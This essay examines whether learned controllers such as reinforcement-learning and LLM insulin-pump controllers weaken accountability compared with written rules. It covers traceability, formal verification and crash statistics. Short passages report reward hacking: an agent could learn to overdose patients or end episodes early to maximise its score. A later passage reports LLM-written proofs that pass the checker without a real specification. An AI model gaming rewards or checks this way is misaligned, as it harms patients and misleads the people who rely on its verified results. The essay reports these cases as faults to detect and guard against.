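# Inspecting and answering for rule-based, reinforcement-learning and large language model systems in safety-critical use

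## Three ways to build a system that decides, and what accountability requires

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include railway signals, aircraft collision warnings and drug infusion pumps. For decades the software in such systems ran on rules written by engineers and specialists. Expert systems took that idea furthest. An expert system has a rule base, a store of if-then rules taken from human experts, and an inference engine, a program that works out which rules apply to a case and in what order.

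Two other kinds of system have since come into use for the same kinds of decision. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. An LLM has billions of weights, and its developers train it first to predict text and then to follow instructions. For both kinds of system, people write the training procedure rather than the behaviour, which results from the training. If such a system hurts someone, a court or safety inspector may find no written rule that explains why. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much that matters for accountability.

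### One decision, built three ways

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce the insulin that controls blood sugar. Many wear a pump that supplies it around the clock and a sensor that reads their glucose every five minutes. Too little insulin damages the body over years, while too much can lead to coma or death. So when glucose is falling, someone or something has to decide whether the pump should keep delivering insulin or stop.

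*Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* (Dave, Erraguntla and colleagues, 2021) describes the short rule that Tandem's t:slim X2 pump uses to suspend insulin. The pump forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead by simple linear regression, and it suspends insulin if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or a reading falls below 70. The suspension lasts between five minutes and two hours, and delivery resumes once glucose begins to rise. For example, if four readings taken five minutes apart are 130, 122, 114 and 106, the forecast is 58, so the pump suspends insulin.

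An inspector who opened this device would find two thresholds, a straight line and a timer, and could work out with a pencil what any run of readings would produce. The inspector could also question the choice of 80. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, a review of such devices, describes a rival pump that measures from a low limit the user sets, so the makers of the two pumps evidently chose differently. Two conditions hardly need an inference engine, but a full expert system for diabetes might hold hundreds of rules about meals, exercise and illness. It could list the rules it had applied when a user asked, as the medical program MYCIN did in the 1970s.

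Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, built the pump controller another way, on 30 simulated patients. Every five minutes their agent receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and it outputs a new dose. Half of its output range means "no insulin", so stopping is simply one of the doses available. Nobody specifies when to stop. A reward function, the formula that scores the agent's results during training, does the steering instead. Theirs is the negative of an existing medical risk score:

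risk(b) = 10 · (3.35506 · (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

Here b is blood glucose in mg/dL. The risk is zero at about 139 and equally high at 70 and 280, so a fall of about 70 is as bad as a rise of about 140. Training then adjusts the policy, the mapping from situations to actions, to raise the expected total reward. The reward at each step is weighted 1% less than the reward at the step before.

Inspecting the reward function can reveal mistakes. The formula above includes a pair of brackets missing from the paper's printed version. Without them, the calculated risk keeps shrinking as glucose falls to about 3 mg/dL, so an agent trained on that score would learn to overdose its patients. The code evidently had the brackets, because the trained agents left the simulated patients in hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose, for 6 days in total, compared with 4,610 under a baseline controller.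 Fox and colleagues caught a subtler problem themselves. The reward is never positive and the simulation ends when glucose reaches an extreme, so an agent could get the best total by driving glucose to an extreme as early as possible. They added a penalty of 100,000 points for doing so.

A reader can find both faults with a calculator. But the decision to stop the insulin comes from the policy, which is a neural network, and not from the reward function. An inspector who opened the network would find arrays of numbers, none of which is the threshold. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, compares such weights with the rule traces of older systems and judges the weights "unlikely to be informative to anyone". Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explaining AI systems*, explain why. Each arithmetical step in the network is simple, but the sequence of steps doesn't correspond to any idea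 its developers had about the task.

The LLM version looks easier to follow. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, turns the patient's data into a short text giving current glucose, a trend such as "rising rapidly", recent readings and the insulin still active in the body. An LLM with 8 billion weights reads the text and replies with a dose and a plain-language rationale. Other researchers have trained LLMs on whole medical records. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five endocrinologists reviewed 300 recommendations from three such models, and 32 were judged potentially risky by at least one reviewer.

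An inspector who opened Sarkar's controller would find text inputs, text outputs and, between them, weights as opaque as the reinforcement-learning policy. The rationale reads like an answer to "why did it stop?", but it may not describe what produced the dose, and Sarkar says the explanation is "not treated as evidence of safety". A layer of fixed rules checks every dose before the pump acts. One rule cancels any extra insulin when glucose is near or below 100 mg/dL and falling faster than 2 mg/dL a minute. Sarkar's results come only from a simulator and are mixed. The better of the two LLMs kept simulated adults in the healthy range 73.5% of the time, against 69.8% for a conventional controller that had meal information, but its rate of catastrophic glucose levels was 1.6%, against 0.35%.

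Sarkar trained the LLMs to copy the doses of a reinforcement-learning agent. One controller therefore combines all three approaches, with an LLM that learned from a reward-trained policy and operates within written rules. Mixtures like this are common. Fox's policy is a neural network, the developers of LLMs use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and even Tandem's rule fits a line to data. Berkouk and colleagues treat rule-based and learned AI as ideal types and don't expect every program to fit neatly into one or the other (the same blur affects the legal definition of AI). The useful distinction for accountability is narrower, between behaviour fixed by a sentence that a person wrote and behaviour fixed by the outcome of training. "Learned behaviour" means the latter, whatever else the device contains.

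### Inspectable, predictable, governable

"Transparent" can refer to three different properties, and a system can have some of them without the others, so it is not enough to say that the written rule is transparent and the other two systems aren't.

Inspectability is the extent to which a person can find out what a system will do, and why, by examining it. It depends partly on who is examining the system. Preece points out that even in the 1970s, developers wanted explanations that helped them find bugs, while users wanted reasons to trust the system, and one explanation rarely served both.

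Predictability is how well someone can anticipate a system's behaviour in a new situation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with imaginary self-driving cars that all have an average success rate of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's depend on the fog. For others, the pattern is very hard to find, if it exists. A passenger can plan around the car that struggles in fog without knowing how it works inside. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a United Nations study of military AI, likewise treats acting as people expect and acting for reasons they can understand as separate requirements.

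Governability is how well people can notice a system's errors, stop them and correct them without causing new ones. The term comes from military policy. The US Department of Defense adopted it as a principle in 2020, requiring the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, and NATO uses nearly the same wording. The definition here adds correction because switching off an insulin pump leaves a diabetic without insulin, which is dangerous. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also includes correction, describing control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour.

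Insulin pumps in real use show that a system can be predictable without being inspectable. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a controller in which a small neural network replaced a conventional dosing algorithm. Six adults used it for a week in ordinary life. 99% of the network's automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's, and there were no deviations when glucose was below 70. Nobody can read the network, but anyone who knows the original algorithm can predict the network's doses fairly exactly. It is unclear how far this holds for patients unlike those six.

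In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight reinforcement-learning methods designed to respect safety limits, using simulations of three diabetes types and three age groups. Policies that kept within the limits on their training patients frequently broke them on new patients. The same experiments suggest that such a policy can still be governable. Kwon and colleagues added a runtime monitor, which they call a shield, that forecasts the patient's glucose after each candidate action and penalises dangerous actions. Time in the healthy range rose by 13 to 14% for two of the stronger methods, without retraining.

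The shield deserves scrutiny before anyone relies on it, because its forecaster is itself a learned model. Its penalties make a bad action less likely but don't rule it out, and the designers switch off the forecasting between 60 and 80 mg/dL because it overreacted to noise in that range. The only part that doesn't depend on a learned forecast is a written rule that blocks all insulin and recommends sugar below 60 mg/dL.

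A further risk with LLMs is that their output feels predictable because anyone can read it. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 120 versions of a caregiver's question about a diabetic child with high glucose to current LLMs. They counted answers that advised insulin immediately without adequately warning about insulin already in the child's body, which can lead to dangerously low glucose. The rate was 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface, which received 50 of the questions. Adding a phrase that named the child's insulin regimen brought the rate to 38.3% or lower in all four models tested with it. The failure almost disappeared when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal, which is sensible behaviour. Still, a parent who had read one good answer would have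 had little idea what the next would leave out.

Written rules don't guarantee that people can govern a system either. If Tandem's rule were burned into a chip with no off switch and no way to change the 80, people could read every part of it and predict its response to any set of readings, but nobody could do anything about it if 80 turned out to be wrong for small children.

### What a forum needs from a machine

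Accountability, unlike these properties, is a relation between people or organisations. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. In his definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The forum can then question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

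Bovens's definition of accountability requires the possibility of consequences, since without it an actor is merely providing information. Transparency alone doesn't meet the definition, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. For example, a manufacturer could post every rule in its pump online without being accountable to anyone.

The definition also rules out the pump as the actor, because a pump cannot owe anyone an explanation and a penalty means nothing to it. If a patient is found unconscious, the actors are the manufacturer, the clinic that chose the settings, and perhaps the regulator that approved the device. The pump matters because of what the actors and the forum can establish from it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality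 and responsibility, assessing conduct and the reasons given for it, and sanctioning what was inappropriate. Combining this list with Bovens's stages gives four needs.

The forum needs a record. For Tandem's rule, the glucose readings and suspension times would be almost enough. Sarkar's design needs more, because the safety layer can change the LLM's proposed dose before the patient receives it. A log of delivered doses alone would not show whether the LLM or the safety layer stopped the insulin.

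Accountability requires both a causal explanation and a justification. It has to be possible to say that the pump stopped because the forecast of 58 was below the threshold of 80, and also why 80 was an acceptable choice. A written rule supplies the causal explanation with little extra work, but a person always has to provide the justification, whether for a threshold, a reward function or a decision to trust an LLM.

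Accountability needs a responsible person or body with enough control over the machine's behaviour that judging them makes sense. It also needs a means of correction. This goes slightly beyond Bovens's definition, which requires only that the actor may face consequences, though the consequences Bovens lists include a forum's power to block or amend a decision. Correction is included here because a fine does little for the next patient if thousands of pumps still have the same fault.

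The question is whether replacing written rules with learned behaviour necessarily weakens accountability, judged by those needs, or does so only under some conditions. One learned system that gave its forum as good a record, reason, responsible person and means of correction as the rules it replaced would show that the loss is avoidable. Examples of badly documented learned systems, however many, would not prove the loss necessary, since their owners might have documented rules just as badly. The comparison must therefore be with rule systems as organisations actually keep them. Berkouk and colleagues cite public administrations that calculate payments with plain written rules and still cannot explain the results, because decades of changes in the law have accumulated in the code.

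## The case that accountability needs explicit rules

### Traceability in aircraft software

The most detailed version of this case comes from aviation. US and European regulators accept a standard called DO-178C for the software aboard aircraft. It requires developers to document which code implements each requirement and which tests check it, a practice called traceability. An inspector can then trace a requirement to its code, or a line of code to the requirement that justifies it. Developers must remove or account for any line that serves no requirement.

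The standard also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C, for failures that would seriously burden the crew, the tests must run every statement. At level B, for hazardous failures, the tests must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

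Tandem's rule is short enough to show what level A would involve, although DO-178C doesn't cover insulin pumps. The pump suspends insulin if the forecast is below 80 or the latest reading is below 70. One test might use a forecast of 100 and a reading of 90, which should leave the insulin running. Two more tests would lower only the forecast, to 75, or only the reading, to 65, and each should stop the insulin. If a programmer had typed 7 instead of 70, the test with the low reading would expose the mistake. Level B tests could miss it, because they could trigger the suspension with a low forecast alone.

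The test with the low reading also shows how two requirements can conflict. A reading of 65 with a forecast of 100 usually means that glucose is already rising, and Tandem's pump resumes delivery when glucose rises. Somebody has to decide which requirement takes priority and record the decision. After an accident, an investigator could then trace the pump's behaviour to a line of code, and from there to the requirement and the people who approved it.

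A trained network breaks this chain, although it can pass the coverage tests with ease. The program that runs a network multiplies and adds in the same order for every input and contains hardly any decisions, so a few inputs can exercise almost all of it. The behaviour depends on the weights, and no requirement leads to any particular weight, because each one influences the response to a great many inputs. Often the detailed requirement doesn't exist either. Developers train networks to recognise runways because nobody can specify a runway in terms of pixels. (European aviation regulators have proposed tracing requirements to the training data instead.)

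*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey by the AI safety organisation MIRI, describes suspicion of neural networks as common in the field. The reason it quotes from earlier work on safety-related systems is that nobody can feasibly prove that a network will do well on every possible input, however accurate it is on the available data. According to the survey, logic-based systems may not stay more transparent as they grow. A program with 200 rules may be clearer than a statistical network with 200 nodes, but the comparison is harder with 100,000 of each.

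Safety engineers have sometimes distrusted written rules too. In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, Harper collected advice from a mailing-list debate among such engineers in 2000. They recommended redesigning the system without AI. If the customer refused, the developer should surround the AI with conventional interlocks or, if that was impossible, withdraw from the project. Harper counted expert systems as AI. Their rules were readable, but people couldn't tell from reading them whether the behaviour they produced together was correct. He points out that a formal method can show that a design matches its specification, but not that the specified behaviour is right.

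### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an organisation already relying on an opaque model should not try to restore accountability by having a second program explain the model's decisions afterwards. Such an explanation is a simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a judge looking at one defendant can't tell whether that case is among the other 10%.

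An explanation that always predicts a system's output correctly may still give the wrong reason for it. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal record correlate with race, so COMPAS might produce the same pattern without using race. A defendant who wanted to challenge the score would need to know whether COMPAS used race.

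Her alternative is to build a model that people can read in the first place. One of her examples is an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the search produced three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

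Rudin explains the three-rule list's strong performance using what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. Finite data can't single out one of them. For example, a model that gets 70% of 1,000 test cases right has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a rival that scores 69% may be just as good. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably contains a function that a simple model can approximate closely enough to be in the set too.

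This argument is probabilistic, and she presents it as a theory that would explain her experience, not as a proof. Her experience is fairly strong evidence. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. She had not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. She therefore suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good readable model exists. A weaker rule would make sellers report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Under either rule, a forum could ask the seller to justify the model's opacity as well as the individual decision.

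The usual reply is that the argument works best for data in tables, where each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. Glucose readings and insulin doses are this kind of data. The small network that six adults used for a week gave almost the same doses as a conventional algorithm, so a readable equivalent existed. Under the stricter proposal, the network's developers would have had to explain why they didn't use that equivalent.

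In a photograph, by contrast, each column is the brightness of one pixel, which means almost nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that readability is much harder to define there. She describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with parts of its training images. For example, it might match the bird's head to the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. But learned weights still determine what counts as similar, so the user can see which parts matched but not why. She offers no comparable example for language. It is hard to imagine a short rule list that could answer a parent's free-form question about a diabetic child's glucose, so for that task the recommendation to use a simpler model amounts to little more than advice not to use an LLM.

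Her examples also blur what counts as an explicit rule. A training algorithm learned the three-rule list, whereas experts designed COMPAS by hand. The COMPAS documentation suggests that people could follow the system if its owner published it. Her argument therefore supports rules that people can read, whether learned or handwritten, but not handwritten rules that the owner keeps secret.

### The responsibility gap

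*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, is about blame rather than explanation. Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have some control over it and can foresee how it will behave. The makers of an ordinary machine meet both conditions because they decide what it will do. They describe this in a manual, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility.

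Matthias argues that it would be unjust to blame the maker of a learning machine for behaviour the maker did not choose and could not have predicted. It would also be unjust to blame the operator, who is even less able to predict it, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Nobody is therefore responsible for some harms. More careful engineering wouldn't close this gap, because people use these machines for tasks nobody knows how to program. On this account, rule-based programs are the best for accountability, since a programmer can find the faulty rule and change it.

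The obvious reply is that the maker controlled the decision to release the machine and knew that it couldn't fully predict the result. Responsibility doesn't require foreseeing the exact accident. The owner of a tiger can't know which visitor it will attack, but courts hold the owner liable anyway. The reply is even stronger for systems that stop learning before they go on sale, because the maker can test the exact version that customers will use.

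Under this reply, somebody is answerable for the harm, and to that extent Matthias's conclusion is too pessimistic. But identifying them may not be enough in practice. Rudin describes a "conflict of responsibility", unrelated to foresight, in which a company profits from selling a risk score while a prisoner whose score contains a typing error serves extra years. A court could fix that by changing who is liable.

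It is harder to decide what standard the court should use to judge the maker. Doctors can testify about whether Tandem's threshold of 80 was reasonable, but in a dispute over a trained policy, the court must decide whether the maker had tested it enough to justify selling it. That depends on how much a test reveals about untested situations.

### Testing without a theory

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that testing a large neural network shows only how it behaves in the cases tested. In his account, engineers usually trust a device because tests support their theory of how it turns inputs into outputs, and that theory covers the untested cases. For example, engineers know why a steam locomotive stays on the rails, so nobody assessing one has to consider how it would behave on a beach.

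Worden asks the reader to imagine a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even after it passes 120 tests, nobody should trust its next answer, because any entry might be wrong and the correct entries are no evidence about the others. An ordinary calculator deserves trust after the same 120 tests because it follows a short procedure that engineers can prove correct for every pair of numbers. A theory of a large network would be like the table, a list of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from it would be to run the network. He adds that further training can't help, since it only gives the theory more to describe.

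As stated, this claim is too strong, because statistics can support a claim about untested cases without any theory of the device if the tests are a random sample of the cases it will meet in use. If the device fails with probability p, it passes n such tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When it passes all n, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which is 2.5% for 120 tests. Researchers have also proved properties of some small networks over whole ranges of inputs.

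However, testing cannot provide enough statistical evidence for the systems where the stakes are highest. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight, and the conditions of use would have to stay the same throughout. Nobody can test conventional software that long either, but its engineers can also rely on requirements, code and proofs, and they have much less of this evidence for a large network. So Worden's conclusion seems roughly right for the most dangerous systems but too strong for systems such as a diagnostic aid that only has to make fewer mistakes than doctors do.

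He accepts that some uses of neural networks can be safe, including driverless taxis and medical diagnosis under the right conditions. The safety argument then has to cover the whole system, which needs an outer layer that can reject any of the network's outputs. He wants that layer to consist of symbolic AI or conventional software, so that engineers can have a theory of it. The engineers on Harper's mailing list recommended a similar approach in 2000, and Sarkar's LLM pump controller similarly uses fixed rules to check every dose.

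### What machine-checked proofs add

Explicit code can be formally verified, which goes well beyond testing. Engineers state a property as a theorem about a program and prove that it holds for every input the theorem covers. This used to be too laborious for most projects. MIRI's survey quotes a 1993 warning that formal verification might suit only "relatively modest applications", and mentions a celebrated project that applied it to about a tenth of the system.

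LLMs have reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs that its model Claude wrote for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. The team turned the expected result of each test into a theorem, and Claude proved that the test program would exit normally, with no crash or memory error, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found.

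Nobody has to trust Claude, because a small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had given this as a reason to expect LLMs to be good at writing proofs, since the checker rejects a hallucinated proof and the LLM tries again. A forum gets an unusual kind of statement, one that covers every case in a defined range and that a sceptic can recheck by running the checker.

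The statement is narrow, though. The proofs cover 239 test programs, each running as a single thread on a mathematical model of Linux and one type of processor. The theorem would still be true if a library returned wrong answers without crashing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. He points out that the checker checks the proof, but people still have to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker itself.

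In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal in about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to check or take on trust the specifications and machine description that the proof rests on, which run to about 26,000 lines. This is about 0.4% of the length of the proof, but still as much text as a long technical book.

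A careless specification can make a proof almost worthless. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list but whose specification only requires the result not to be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies that specification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Vempaty and colleagues also measured how often an LLM ties its proofs to a specification. Using a method from earlier research, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 solutions to 164 short programming problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The worked examples in the prompt also lacked such a statement, so this is better evidence about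 how people report success rates than about what Claude can do. They then used a stricter system of their own, which rejects any program that isn't tied to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the programs it had verified still failed hidden tests.

### Explicit code that nobody has read

AI makes explicit code easier to verify, but it also writes a great deal of that code. Gavran (2026) writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI agents "leave a hole in our understanding of the programs they write". To fill that hole, Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

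Rules written by an LLM are a problem for the case for explicit rules, which tends to assume that a rule has an author who chose it for a reason. Suppose an LLM had written Tandem's suspension rule, nobody had read it, and a checker had confirmed that the pump always suspends insulin when the glucose forecast is below 80. After an accident, an investigator could still find the 80 in the code, which they couldn't do with a trained policy. But if the LLM had also written the specification, perhaps nobody could explain why the threshold was 80 and not 90.

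A developer who followed DO-178C properly would catch this, because the standard requires every line of code to trace back to a requirement that people have reviewed. Most software isn't held to such a standard. When proofs replace the reading of code, somebody has to have read the specification, which for Signal means the 26,000 lines, and be ready to defend it.

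## The case that accountability does not depend on readable rules

Somebody may be able to defend the decision to use a machine even if nobody can read how it decides. Some philosophers argue that good evidence of how well a system performs can replace an understanding of how it works. Other writers, mostly scholars of computing and its governance, argue that accountability has always rested on people and organisations, so the readability of the machine matters less than the records its makers keep and the penalties they face.

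### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the argument from performance in 2019, using the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The best evidence for a drug comes from randomised trials, which can show that it works without showing why. These trials assign patients by chance to a treatment or control group and compare the outcomes.

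Explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. The theory was plausible, but trials eventually showed it was false. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

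London thinks it is reasonable to expect structural engineers to explain their designs, because they know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Medicine seldom has knowledge of that kind. If a regulator insists on a readable diagnostic program that is less accurate than an opaque one, some patients will go undiagnosed, and the readable program's explanation may be wrong. London would still let hospitals use opaque programs only for tasks on which researchers had tested them, after trials against standard care, and would require hospitals to recheck the programs' accuracy as medical practice changed.

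Tandem's insulin rule supports part of this argument. A doctor defending its threshold of 80 would cite outcomes in patients who wore the pump, and the same kind of evidence could support a neural network.

A pneumonia project described by the computer scientist Rich Caruana is harder for London to deal with. The researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, and a neural network did this most accurately. A second program, trained on the same records, produced a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in those records did die less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home might have sent home the people who most needed treatment. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They then decided against using the network, which had probably learned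 the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

London answers that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that a hospital should use it only for that question. This is right, but somebody first has to notice that the hospital is asking a different question. Testing the network on more of the hospital's past patients wouldn't have helped, since the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care. A trial in which the program actually decided who went home would have exposed the fault, but patients might have died, whereas reading the rule exposed it with almost no effort or risk.

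The need for readable rules also depends on whether a person can review the program's output before it affects the patient. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque medical programs that act autonomously, but not against all opaque medical AI. A doctor can ignore an odd prediction about an asthmatic patient, whereas an insulin pump acts every five minutes, mostly with nobody watching.

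### Whether human experts are any easier to inspect

Critics of opaque AI often contrast it with judges, doctors and officials, who can give reasons for what they decide. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that such reasons don't reveal how the person reached the decision. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer, for example, may take a liking to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason for approving the loan.

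Society accepts those reasons anyway, because they let others dispute the decision. Zerilli and colleagues classify this kind of explanation using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, between explaining behaviour by physics, by the design of the mechanism, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that is a good explanation even without an account of her neurons. They think explanations of a program's decisions should resemble this one. They criticise a 2018 report by a committee of the UK House of Lords, which called it unacceptable to use AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. In their view, human decision-makers couldn't meet that standard either.

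Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises in order to reject it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The first premise is plausible for much expert judgement. For example, a radiologist who sees a tumour at a glance may not be able to say much about how they recognised it.

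Human opacity gives weaker support for conclusions about what people may ask of machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue against this inference using the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the aircraft's nose down after a single faulty sensor misreported its angle. The fault was a design that relied on one sensor, and an explanation that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it would leave that out. When a machine malfunctions, people need to know about its design. They can also change that design, which they can't do with a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people bear more responsibility for it.

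The software in that case was conventional, so investigators could find the design fault by examining it. If a trained network had controlled the aircraft's nose, they might have found only that it responded badly to a false reading. Investigators sometimes look for the mechanism behind human decisions too. After an air crash, they test the pilots for alcohol and reconstruct how much the pilots had slept.

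There are other reasons to demand more of a machine than of a doctor. A doctor who harms a patient through carelessness can lose their licence, which gives them a reason to be careful, but no such penalty applies to a network. A network's mistake can also affect more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because every copy of the network repeats it. The double-standard argument therefore counts against demanding a complete explanation of every decision, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless.

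Hospitals trust doctors whose brains they can't inspect because those doctors have passed exams and worked under supervision for years. The nearest equivalent for a machine is a test record, but basic probability limits what that record can establish.

### How much a clean record proves

The 3/n limit comes from the chance, (1 − p)ⁿ, that a system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without failing. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

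(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing n trials without a failure. For example, if 300 people use a new insulin pump and none falls into a coma, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If there has been one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7 for 95% confidence.

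The same formula works for hours or miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied it to driverless cars in 2016. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show that their death rate was at most half the human rate, the cars would have to drive twice as far without a death.

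A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to complete the three billion failure-free hours that aviation's target requires. Test records alone therefore can't justify extending London's argument from medicine to flight-control software. Trials can measure harms that affect one patient in a hundred, or even one in a few thousand, but the failures that must be ruled out in aviation are too rare to expect during testing.

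### Waymo's crash record

Road traffic lies between these extremes, and driverless cars provide the largest public test of the argument from performance. Waymo runs driverless taxis whose software relies heavily on neural networks. In September 2026 it published figures for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

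Waymo's analysts compare its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. They had about 3 of these more serious crashes, while average local drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

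Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three of the cities because it had none there. The formula shows how differently to read that percentage in each city.

| City | Waymo's miles | Human rate of serious-injury crashes, per million miles | Highest plausible Waymo rate (3/n), per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
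| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

By this measure, the cars are almost certainly much safer than average drivers in Los Angeles and probably safer in Austin, though the margin in Austin could be small. The Atlanta figure is very weak evidence on its own, because average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record over the same distance. Any of these zeros could rise, since Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

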